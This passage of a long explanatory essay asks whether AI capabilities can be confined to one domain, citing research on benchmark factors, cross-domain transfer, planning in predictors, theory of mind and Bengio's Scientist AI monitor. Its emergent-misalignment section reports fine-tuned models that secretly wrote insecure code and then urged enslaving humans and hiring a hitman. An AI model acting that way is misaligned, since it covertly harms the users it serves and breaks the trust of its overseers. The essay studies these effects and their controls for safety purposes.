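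Zhu tried to remove that effect by predicting each benchmark score from the model's release date and looking for a general factor in what the date did not predict. In the invented table, this would leave nothing. In the real data, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With so few models, the size of the fall is very uncertain, and Zhu's range runs from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Still, a large general factor probably remains among models of the same age. It could come from a shared mechanism, or it could arise because developers with more money can afford more training in every subject.

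Krakauer reports signs that the factor is weakening. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length arrived. But the later figure is based on four models, and one factor still dominates in Zhu's much larger sample from 2026.

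Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why a model's abilities might improve together, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve them all together. In the contingent one, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark results would look similar either way. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, weaker component of the benchmark scores, which it nicknames "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models did well at office and computer tasks and less well at video and very hard mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

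The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against measuring intelligence on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any weighting of the countless possible goals and environments is arbitrary. Suppose one system scores 90 on proofs and 30 on understanding people, and another scores 50 and 60. The first has the higher average if both skills count equally (60 to 55), but the second does if understanding people counts three times as much (57.5 to 45). They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, worse than people at others, and capable of odd mistakes even where it is brilliant.

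Their argument counts against Ruthenis's all-or-nothing view of general intelligence. It also means that anyone testing whether a capability is bounded can't infer weakness from a silly mistake, or strength elsewhere from an excellent result on one type of task. In defence of a general factor, one average score in Zhu's data predicted 77 per cent of the variation on economic benchmarks it had not included, and using several factors only raised this to 81 per cent. But all those benchmarks measure things that developers already want from language models, so a model's place on such a leaderboard should not be used to judge its skill at, say, manipulation. An uneven profile also doesn't show that abilities are separable, because a single mechanism can be much more useful for some tasks than for others.

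### Training on one subject and testing on the rest

Experiments on a single model address the question more directly. Most of the recent ones use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever produced the right answers. In a common version, each attempt gets the value (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of *r* across the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

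Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned through reinforcement learning, and another learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model. Their scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
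|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning actions (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both copies improved about equally at mathematics, so it was the training method, not the subject, that made one better at programming and the other worse. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement changed the model's internal activity less than imitation did, and that the words it made more likely were mostly ones that connect steps in reasoning, such as "but" and "so". A habit of checking and reconsidering would help with many subjects. Some of the larger gains may simply come from learning to answer in the expected form. A model fresh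 from pretraining often fails a test because it doesn't do this, and practice at answering any kind of question would help.

Other experiments found much less transfer. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, code, or knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests and lost an average of 1.8 points across the rest. It improved at programming but got worse at the knowledge-heavy subjects. The copy trained on code also got worse at those subjects. Oddly, the copy trained on the knowledge-heavy subjects got worse at them but improved at mathematics. Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the versions they were trained from. On average,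 the published models scored 2.9 points higher inside their training domain and 3.2 points lower outside it.

The models' starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model's outputs, so it had fewer general habits left to pick up. Huan and colleagues began with a model without this training. Model size may matter too, although *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that mathematics training did not readily help with code or science, and that the largest models tested, with 14 billion weights, got worse at a logic puzzle as training continued.

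Results conflict about which subjects transfer best. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on six subjects separately, with 1,000 problems for each. Practice at reading tables raised accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while practice at mathematics raised it by 5.0. They rank mathematics among the least transferable of the six. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks it first of four. That paper uses a stricter measure, the minimum accuracy that a statistical proof can guarantee. Mathematics practice raised that guarantee for general reasoning by 25.9 points, while training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the guarantee for mathematics by 4 points. Developers can therefore predict little from the subject alone about where training will have effects,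 and would have to measure the transfer for the model and training method they use.

Yang and colleagues estimate transfer during training from the slopes that training computes anyway. Let *g*₁ be the list of slopes for the subject in practice and *g*₂ the list for another subject. After a small step of size η on the first subject, the error on the second changes from *L*₂ to about

*L*₂ − η(*g*₁ · *g*₂),

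where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a network with only two weights, in which the slopes for mathematics are (2, 1). If the slopes for programming are (1, 1), the product is 3, and a step on mathematics improves programming. If the slopes for medicine are (−1, 2), the product is 0, and medicine stays as it was. With slopes of (−1, 1) the product is −1, and the subject gets worse.

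Ideally, for a developer who wants to confine a skill, each training step would leave the model's error on every subject outside the domain unchanged. Gradient training neither causes nor prevents this. Even if it happened, the training would not remove anything the model had already learned about those subjects.

How far training in one domain improves a model in others seems to depend heavily on what the model has already learned. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second program scoring their answers. They improved at mathematics and code almost as much as models that had practised mathematics with checked answers. In a case like this, a short period of reinforcement learning probably teaches little mathematics and mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. If so, leaving mathematics out of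 post-training would do little to keep a model weak at it.

The drops in scores outside mathematics don't show that training confined the models to mathematics either. The imitation-trained copy of Qwen, which fell from 10.0 to 1.7 per cent on conversation questions, may have lost the ability to answer them or only the habit of answering in a suitable form. Huan and colleagues measured performance under ordinary conditions and did not try hard to recover the old ability. None of these experiments produced a model bounded to mathematics under the definition of a bounded capability, which allows further prompting and training up to some budget.

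### Improvement piece by piece

Some people who build AI describe similarly patchy transfer in their work. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning project, writes in a letter titled *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that pretraining on the public web gave models a broad base. But a laboratory that wants better answers about a narrow area of finance or healthcare, he writes, may have to find, clean and rewrite a large amount of text on it. Developers may also build many simulated websites to teach a model to use a web browser. Ng notes that people can generalise much further from far less practice. Epoch AI likewise takes the heavy spending on specialised practice environments as evidence for its contingent world, but concedes that developers might spend the money even if practice transferred well.

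If Ng is right, developers have more control over what a model is good at than the argument from general methods implies. A laboratory that never builds practice environments for manipulation may end up with a model that is worse at manipulating people than it could have been. The model would still have some skill at it, because language models learn about people from ordinary text, and the weakness would last only until someone else built such environments.

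Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the field should stop aiming at generality. They argue that even humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen, they write, seems superb at chess only by comparison with other people, since an ordinary computer program plays far better. They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method beats all others when performance is averaged over every possible problem. They argue that a system with limited resources will do better at a few tasks if it does not use computing power on unrelated ones.

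The theorem gives less support than they suggest. It covers every possible problem, including those where past examples carry no information about future examples. The problems people care about have much more in common, and reading, arithmetic and knowledge of cause and effect help with many of them. The budget argument is sounder, because a company that needs only translation has good reason to prefer a smaller model that does only translation.

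But the paper's goal is hard to reconcile with confining capabilities to one domain. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can quickly learn to exceed humans at anything important, and they propose measuring progress by speed of adaptation. In the notation used earlier for red and blue cars, they want *C*(*U* | *W*), the training a system needs to learn a new task, to be as low as possible for almost every useful task. A specialist made this way would do one job but could quickly learn others, so its capability would hardly be bounded.

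### How insecure code led to cruel advice

Dispositions can spread in ways that skills often do not. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

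The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. It proposed that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a hitman. The rate rose to about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

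The researchers ran three controls. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure programs also did not become hostile if the user in the training examples had openly asked for them, for instance to teach a class about security. Only the apparent reason for writing the code differed. The researchers suggest that training strengthened the intention that the original examples seemed to imply, that of an assistant secretly harming its user. The third control was a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It complied with them but did not turn hostile in ordinary conversation. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests.

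Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers that it had produced when instructed to be evil, but left that instruction out of the training data. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Hostile answers were most common when the questions had the same format as the training examples. How far a disposition spreads therefore depends on the format of the questions as well as their subject, and a tester who asks questions only in plain prose could miss it.

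Betley and colleagues found that stopping training early would not prevent changes outside the coding task, because these began before the model had finished learning it. They checked an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps as it trained on insecure code. After about 40 steps, its hostility began to diverge from that of the version trained on secure code, while its performance on the coding task was still improving.

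One explanation is that many kinds of harmful behaviour depend on the same learned mechanisms. Later research that Betley and colleagues discuss found internal features that grow stronger during training on insecure code, including a "toxic persona" feature that then becomes active in unrelated conversations. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), showed that a single rank-1 adapter can cause the effect. Such an adapter alters one matrix of weights by multiplying together two lists of numbers. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, so the adapter has no room for a separate rule about each kind of question.

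These experiments show that a developer can change what a model tends to do in areas that the training data never touched. They do not show that a capability spread from code to conversation, because GPT-4o could already write about enslaving humanity if someone drew it out. A company that trained a model to mislead opponents in a negotiation game, for example, could not assume that it would stay honest with its operators. Stating explicitly that deception is part of the game might help, as the experiment with openly requested insecure code suggests.

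### Training a bad disposition into one domain only

A narrow version of the behaviour is possible, but training does not find it by default. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They wanted models that would, for example, give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise. To get them, they added a penalty to the training error:

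total error = error on the harmful examples + β × change in answers to other questions.

The number β sets the weight of the second part, which penalises change. The KL divergence measures this change by comparing the probabilities that the original and new models give to the same possible answers. In one form it is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over those answers, where *p* is the original model's probability for an answer and *q* is the new model's. If the original gives a harmful answer with probability 1 per cent and the new model with 20 per cent, the divergence is about 0.18. If nothing has changed, it is 0. The models learned the narrow behaviour even with this penalty, so a network can have a bad disposition that stays in one domain.

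The general solution that ordinary fine-tuning finds was more efficient and more stable than this narrow one. For a given size of change to the model, it reduced the error on the harmful examples further, and when the learned changes were disturbed slightly, its error rose more slowly. This makes intuitive sense, since a narrow model has to learn both to give bad advice and to recognise when the subject is medicine, while a general one only has to learn the first. The general change also had a larger effect on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that the distinction it relies on was already important in pretraining.

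Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the step size rose and fell during training. No version that learned the advice as well as the others behaved markedly better on other questions. Adjusting the training schedule in the ways they tried does not seem to be enough, so developers have to specify what should stay the same.

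It is less certain how firmly the broad disposition takes hold. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could erase it almost immediately, but much of that result depended on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could move models back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates also vary with the choice of judge and threshold, and that the usual score does not distinguish hostility from a general loss of ability. It addresses this by measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and comparing each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same form. In the original controls, training on secure code did not produce the effect, so it is still hard to dismiss it as mere damage from fine-tuning. But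 a figure such as 20 per cent applies only to a particular set of questions and way of scoring.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty stopped a model from learning some harmless tasks that required answers very unlike its usual ones, though it interfered little with learning to answer questions in Faroese. Mixing in ordinary examples from other subjects did not block learning in this way. Both methods also depend on which questions developers choose for the penalty or the mixture. If they leave out questions about, say, how an AI should treat its operators, the training error does not directly keep the model's answers to those questions from changing.

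## Whether a system that predicts people must be able to plan

GPT-4o could write like a tyrant before anyone fine-tuned it on insecure code, because pretraining had taught it to predict text by many kinds of people. Some researchers think that learning to predict people also gives a network the ability to plan. If they are right, any very good predictor of people will be able to plan.

In a spring 2023 interview, Yudkowsky made the best-known case that a system that predicts people must be able to plan, using himself as the example. A network that predicts what he will write next has to predict someone who sees the world going in a direction he dislikes, asks how he could change it, and sometimes tries to persuade people. Because he chooses his words by planning, he argued, the network can predict them correctly only by working out where that planning leads. A network that can do that can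 plan. He conceded that the argument wasn't airtight, but he did not trust that the network would use all this ability only to imitate him.

The premise about prediction comes from a post Yudkowsky published around the same time, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). It discusses a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a network learning to predict text is learning to predict the processes that produced it. Yudkowsky adds that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor each product to predict what comes next.

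In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could never become smarter than the people who wrote it. He is right that improving beyond that level would still reduce the model's training error, but training may never get it there. One commenter pointed out that a perfect predictor of the web would have to factor the enormous numbers used in encryption, and thought we can learn little about networks of a realistic size from such imaginary predictors. Similarly, a network needs only as much planning ability as its actual accuracy requires.

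### When patterns are enough

Whoever first baked bread had to discover that the dough should rise before it goes into the oven. A model that has read ten thousand recipes can put the steps in that order without searching for a plan, because it has learned what planning usually produces. Much of what people write can be predicted in the same way, including contracts, condolence letters and most emails about meetings.

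An example in Yudkowsky's post supports this objection. He writes that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip does not mostly do it by behaving like a handaxe. A system that predicts planners might also work quite differently from them. But the shortcut fails when the right step depends on a combination of details that no earlier text contained. If the cook has no oven and the guest can't eat wheat, the usual order of steps doesn't help much, and the model has to find a sequence that fits. Another commenter in the same discussion observed that one can predict things without simulating them, but the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the more the predictor's workings must resemble a simulation.

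### Predicting a strong chess player

Chess makes it possible to measure how much planning a prediction needs. Suppose a pattern-based model gives move A a 60 per cent probability, B 25 per cent and C 15 per cent. A looks natural but loses a knight three moves later. A strong player notices this nine times in ten and then chooses between B and C in the same 25:15 ratio, so the true probabilities are about 6, 59 and 35 per cent. Measured by −log *p*, the error used in pretraining, a predictor that looks ahead and gets these probabilities right has an average error 0.66 lower than the pattern-based model's. A weak player notices the trap only one time in twenty, so the true probabilities are about 57, 27 and 16 per cent. Looking ahead then lowers the average error by just 0.002, less than one three-hundredth of the reduction for the strong player.

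Tests on real games suggest the same. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a network that predicts people's moves from the position, the moves just before it and both players' ratings. Without a search program, it predicted the move played 57.1 per cent of the time on 884,049 positions from fast online games. An earlier system, more than four times as large, scored 55.7 per cent without search and 55.9 per cent with it. For this mixed group of players, a better network helped more than search did. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses n-gram models, a crude method that guesses the next move from the short run of moves before it. Even these models can learn something, though the paper reports that accuracy dropped most for novices and experts.

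*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) studied much stronger players. Carlson took the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely, had the engine Stockfish search ahead from each, and trained a small second network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. To isolate the effect of search, he trained two copies of this network on the same games and gave only one Stockfish's results. Search lowered the prediction error by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. The gain was largest, at 41 per cent, in positions like the invented one, where Maia-3's top-rated move failed and the player avoided it.

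Carlson repeated the experiment in Go. Search made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs, but it lowered the error for professionals by about 2 per cent. This held for games from 2025 and for games from 2014 and 2015, when professionals could not have been repeating moves learned from superhuman programs. The pressure to model planning therefore seems to grow with the skill of the person and the accuracy demanded. Still, most of the predictive accuracy comes from recognising patterns, even for the best players. Players rated above 3000 chose one of Maia-3's 16 candidate moves 99.7 per cent of the time.

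Carlson supplied the search from outside, so his results don't show whether training would produce search inside a network. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, provides better evidence. It combines a network with a search program, and the network is trained to predict which moves the search will choose, so it learns to predict a planner. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network without the search program. In positions with a single best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. They also found that activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced information about moves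 up to seven ahead and found signs that the network evaluates several lines of play.

Training a network to predict a planner can produce look-ahead that no programmer wrote, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But Cruz found that the look-ahead varied greatly with the chess position, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned habits can override it. Leela's training was also unusually demanding because nearly every example came from a search, which is true of only some human writing.

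A network can play better than the people it learned to predict, even without planning any better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of online chess games, limiting each model to games between players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

They did this only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how a model turns its predictions into choices. In its standard form, a temperature τ changes the probability *p*(*a*) of a move *a* to

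*p*(*a*)^(1/τ) / Σ *p*(*b*)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all possible moves *b*. Suppose players find the best move 40 per cent of the time and spread the rest evenly over six different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, practically always. The model in effect takes a vote among its players, and their individual mistakes cancel out.

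A vote helps only if people make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because those players' games were less varied. They stress that they found no new abstract reasoning, only the removal of errors. A predictor's superhuman performance is therefore poor evidence that it plans. The experiment also shows that changing one number after training can turn a predictor of weak players into a better player than any of them.

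### Plans inside language models

Language models prepare for some words before they write them. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model began the next line, it had internal activity representing "rabbit", and it ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it.

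Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same thing in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They measured a model's average activity at the end of lines that called for one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to its activity while it read a new line. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed toward rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words before the rhyme changed too, as expected if the model was working toward it. Maar and colleagues found such effects in all the models, including versions without post-training, and call the mechanism universal.

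Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more cautious. They could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that activity. The others used the earlier rhyme word instead, so a network can hold information about what is coming without using it. Reliance on the earlier word may also explain part of what Maar and colleagues saw, because changing a model's activity at the last word of a line could simply change the sound that the model later uses to find a rhyme.

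*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. It counts internal activity as a plan only if the activity stands for a later word and suppressing it changes the next word, changes some of the words in between and removes the later word. By this standard, the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised its answer to the carrot line but planned in some programming tasks. One task was to compute the number of balls in a triangular pyramid *n* layers high, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. The model had internal activity standing for the "2" well before it wrote it. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model switched from the formula to a step-by-step method that gave wrong answers.

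Writing out a plan is also different from using one. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the future moves that language models consider in their written reasoning about a game, checks how well those moves explain the one the model chooses, and concludes that the planning is short-sighted. A model may imitate the careful calculation it has seen in plenty of human text but choose its move on simpler grounds.

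These plans reach only a few words or moves ahead, and deceiving someone over several weeks would require much longer ones. But they show that a system whose job is to predict the next token can plan. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that people predict their next sensation at the same level at which an AI predicts tokens, and that people obviously make plans.

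### Prediction and steering

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction means assigning high probabilities to what one later observes. Steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome, including planning, design and getting around obstacles.

Predictions can be judged by an objective standard. Suppose the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and developers reward a system in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. The system would earn 0.80 on average by claiming to be certain of rain, but only 0.68 by reporting 80 per cent. If they reward the logarithm of the probability instead, claiming certainty risks an infinitely bad score, and reporting 80 per cent earns the best average score. Systems trained this way should give increasingly similar answers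 as they improve. Steering towards an outcome has no such standard, because two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. Developers therefore cannot infer anything from a system's accuracy about which outcomes it would steer towards.

Soares and Yudkowsky do not conclude that developers can build a superhuman system that only predicts. A physicist who wants better predictions has to design experiments, and may find halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a form of steering. This is a serious problem for an AI meant to make scientific discoveries, but less so for a language model in pretraining, which cannot run experiments or choose what to read. Reasoning models can steer more, since they can decide which approach to try and when to give it up. But directing one's own thoughts toward an accurate answer is very different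 from steering the world, and it would take a further argument to show that the first leads to the second.

### Containing a planner without using it

In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested a way to separate planning from action. He imagined a system that takes in a situation and a goal and outputs a plan. The situation can be hypothetical. If asked how to defeat the villain of a fantasy novel, the system would produce a good plan without trying to defeat anyone.

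Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was coherent and would be somewhat safer than an agent. He doubted that gradient training would produce it, because a network trained on imaginary problems might learn a mechanism that also works on real ones. He also warned that a plan that would harm the operators in an imagined situation might harm them in the real one. He told Ngo that the danger came from "the structure of planning", not from caring about reality, as people thought. He said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command" away from being an agent, because it would become dangerous without any internal change if somebody described the real world to it and carried out its answer.

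Ngo wondered whether developers could blur an AI's plans, leaving only the broad outlines, in the hope of removing anything that worked against the people carrying them out. He granted that the helpful and harmful parts of a plan were not different in kind and could not be cleanly separated, though one might be much larger than the other. A vague plan would also be less useful for the difficult work that justified building the planner.

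Alexander took the argument further when he reviewed the conversation. He imagined GPT-∞, a text predictor like GPT-3 but perfectly accurate, and a prompt introducing a list of the actions that a malevolent superintelligent AI took in our present situation. GPT-∞ would need a completely accurate model of such an AI to continue the text correctly. It would then only have to connect that model to its output to become such an AI itself.

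Alexander acknowledges that the thought experiment assumes a great deal. A predictor of human text has to predict what would follow such a heading in a real document, and people have written nearly all such documents so far. The best continuation would probably be a science fiction story with a flawed human plot. GPT-∞ would need a working model of a superintelligence only if the prompt gave strong evidence that a superintelligence had written the text, or if its developers trained it to give true answers rather than likely ones.

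A commenter in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post argued that training a system to predict text also restrains the planner. Text designed to manipulate people and take over the world would be a prediction error, because none of the sources being predicted would have produced it, so training would push against it. Someone replied that this assumes the system ends up doing what its training was meant to teach. The reply is partly right, because training corrects only the errors that occur during training, and a mechanism that never affected the output during training would escape correction. But training would not strengthen such a mechanism either, so one still needs a reason to expect it.

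### How text predictors became agents

Since 2023, developers have deliberately connected planning to action. The simplest way to do this, without changing the model's weights, is to give a pretrained model the start of a record in which a skilled programmer types commands. A program runs each command the model predicts and adds the result to the record, so the model can change files on a real computer while still predicting text.

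Early agents of this kind often strayed from their tasks. One commenter under the 2023 post expected this to continue because each word a model writes takes it a little further from the human text it learned from. When ChatGPT played chess, for example, it might wrongly write that a queen had been captured, then continue as if that were true. Another commenter asked whether contact with the outside world might be enough to correct a model. That is roughly what happened. Developers reinforced attempts that ended in working programs or finished tasks, and agents now run tests, read the error messages and fix their own mistakes.

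This is strong evidence that mechanisms learned for prediction can serve other purposes. The models learned about code and how people break up a job during pretraining, and developers then needed much less training to direct that knowledge toward goals they chose. Nainani and colleagues found a small example of this in Gemma-2-2B, which they compared before and after post-training. The earlier version already planned, but it did worse on programming tasks that involved planning than on those that needed only improvisation, which it solved reliably. Post-training improved the existing planning mechanism. So under the definition of a bounded capability, text predictors are not bounded to prediction at any budget that covers ordinary post-training.

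The success of agents is much weaker evidence that a predictor would start to plan for ends of its own, because people wrote the programs that carry out the commands and chose which results to reinforce. Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code come closer to showing unplanned reuse, since nobody trained those models to praise the enslavement of humanity, but the change still came from examples in which an assistant harmed its user. If a planner inside a network is reused for a new purpose by accident, this will more likely happen during post-training, where planning directly earns reward, than while the network is learning to match human text.

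### Models of other people's beliefs

A manipulator also has to keep track of what the other person believes. Psychologists call this theory of mind and often test it with stories about false beliefs. For example, Anna puts chocolate in a drawer and goes out, Ben moves it to a cupboard, and the person being tested has to say where Anna will look. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave models 40 tasks of this type and counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 of its questions correctly. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children. In an earlier paper, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 could pass such tasks but often failed after a small change to the story, such as making the container transparent.

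*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how models track what characters believe, using stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gives every character, object and state an internal label that records its order in the story, and stores the labels that belong together in one place. When asked what a character believes about an object, the model uses the labels for that character and object to find the label of the right state, then uses that label to retrieve the word for the state. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further label links the two, and the model updates its record of the observer's beliefs with what the other character did.

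Little of this machinery is specific to minds. A model could use the same labels and retrievals to keep track of which key opens which door. That would explain why damaging a model's theory of mind tends to damage other abilities too. In *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) identified the weights that mattered most for false-belief tasks and disturbed as little as 0.001 per cent of a model's weights. The model became much worse at those tasks, but also at understanding language and locating information in a text. Many of the weights were closely tied to how the model encodes word order.

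A more careful intervention might do less damage, perhaps by removing only the links that record who can see whom. But a model without those links would misread novels, court reports and ordinary emails, so it would also get worse at predicting human text. Developers could try to keep models of people out of an AI from the start, but this is unlikely to work if the AI learns from human writing. Persuasion also involves more than tracking beliefs, and researchers measure it separately.

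### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed proposal for an AI that only predicts, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero that year to work on it. One part of the system would produce theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Unlike a chatbot, it would not learn to imitate or please people.

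If *D* is the data and *T* a theory, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *T*) · *P*(*T* | *D*),

where the sum runs over the theories. Each theory's weight *P*(*T* | *D*) is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts the data. Suppose an engineer has written that a bridge is safe. One theory is that the bridge is safe and the engineer honest, and another is that the bridge is unsafe and the builder has paid for a good report. Let the honest theory start at 90 per cent and the bribery theory at 10, and let them give the favorable report probabilities of 95 and 60 per cent. The honest theory then ends up at 0.855/(0.855 + 0.06), or about 93 per cent. A text predictor might just repeat that the bridge is safe, because that is what reports usually state. Scientist AI would treat the report as something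 to explain and put the chance that the bridge is safe at 93 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues want such a system to help researchers and to guard other AIs. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it leads to serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability was too high. Good answers here have the advantage that Soares and Yudkowsky describe. There is one correct probability for given data and starting assumptions, so training has a single target and leaves less room for a hidden goal to affect the answers. Developers would still have to handle forecasts that change what they forecast, such as a warning that makes people withdraw their money from a bank. One remedy is to ask for the probability in a hypothetical world where nobody reads the answer.

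The paper proposes a design and a programme of research but does not report a trained system of this kind. Soares and Yudkowsky's point about experiments also applies here. A system that only explains the data it receives may predict less well than one that can gather more, and a system that chooses its own experiments has started to steer. Bengio and colleagues would have their system assess experiments by how much people could expect to learn from them and leave people to carry them out. This keeps a human between the plan and the action but makes the work somewhat slower.

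The proposal mainly controls what a system tends to do. Scientist AI would still need to understand bribery to judge the engineer's report, and to foresee how manipulation works to guard against a manipulative agent. Someone with free access could write a short program that goes through a list of possible actions *a*, queries the system for the probability that each would bring about a goal *G*, and carries out the action with the largest *P*(*G* | *a*, *D*). That program would be Yudkowsky's one line of outer shell command, and the predictor would then be choosing actions for whoever wrote it. Bengio's design therefore depends on operators who control which questions people can ask and what happens to the answers.

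## Keeping a capability from being learned

Developers could try to stop a system from learning an unwanted capability, instead of controlling how people use it. They could train the system only on the task they want, or train it broadly but leave one subject out.

### Learning a narrow skill from narrow data

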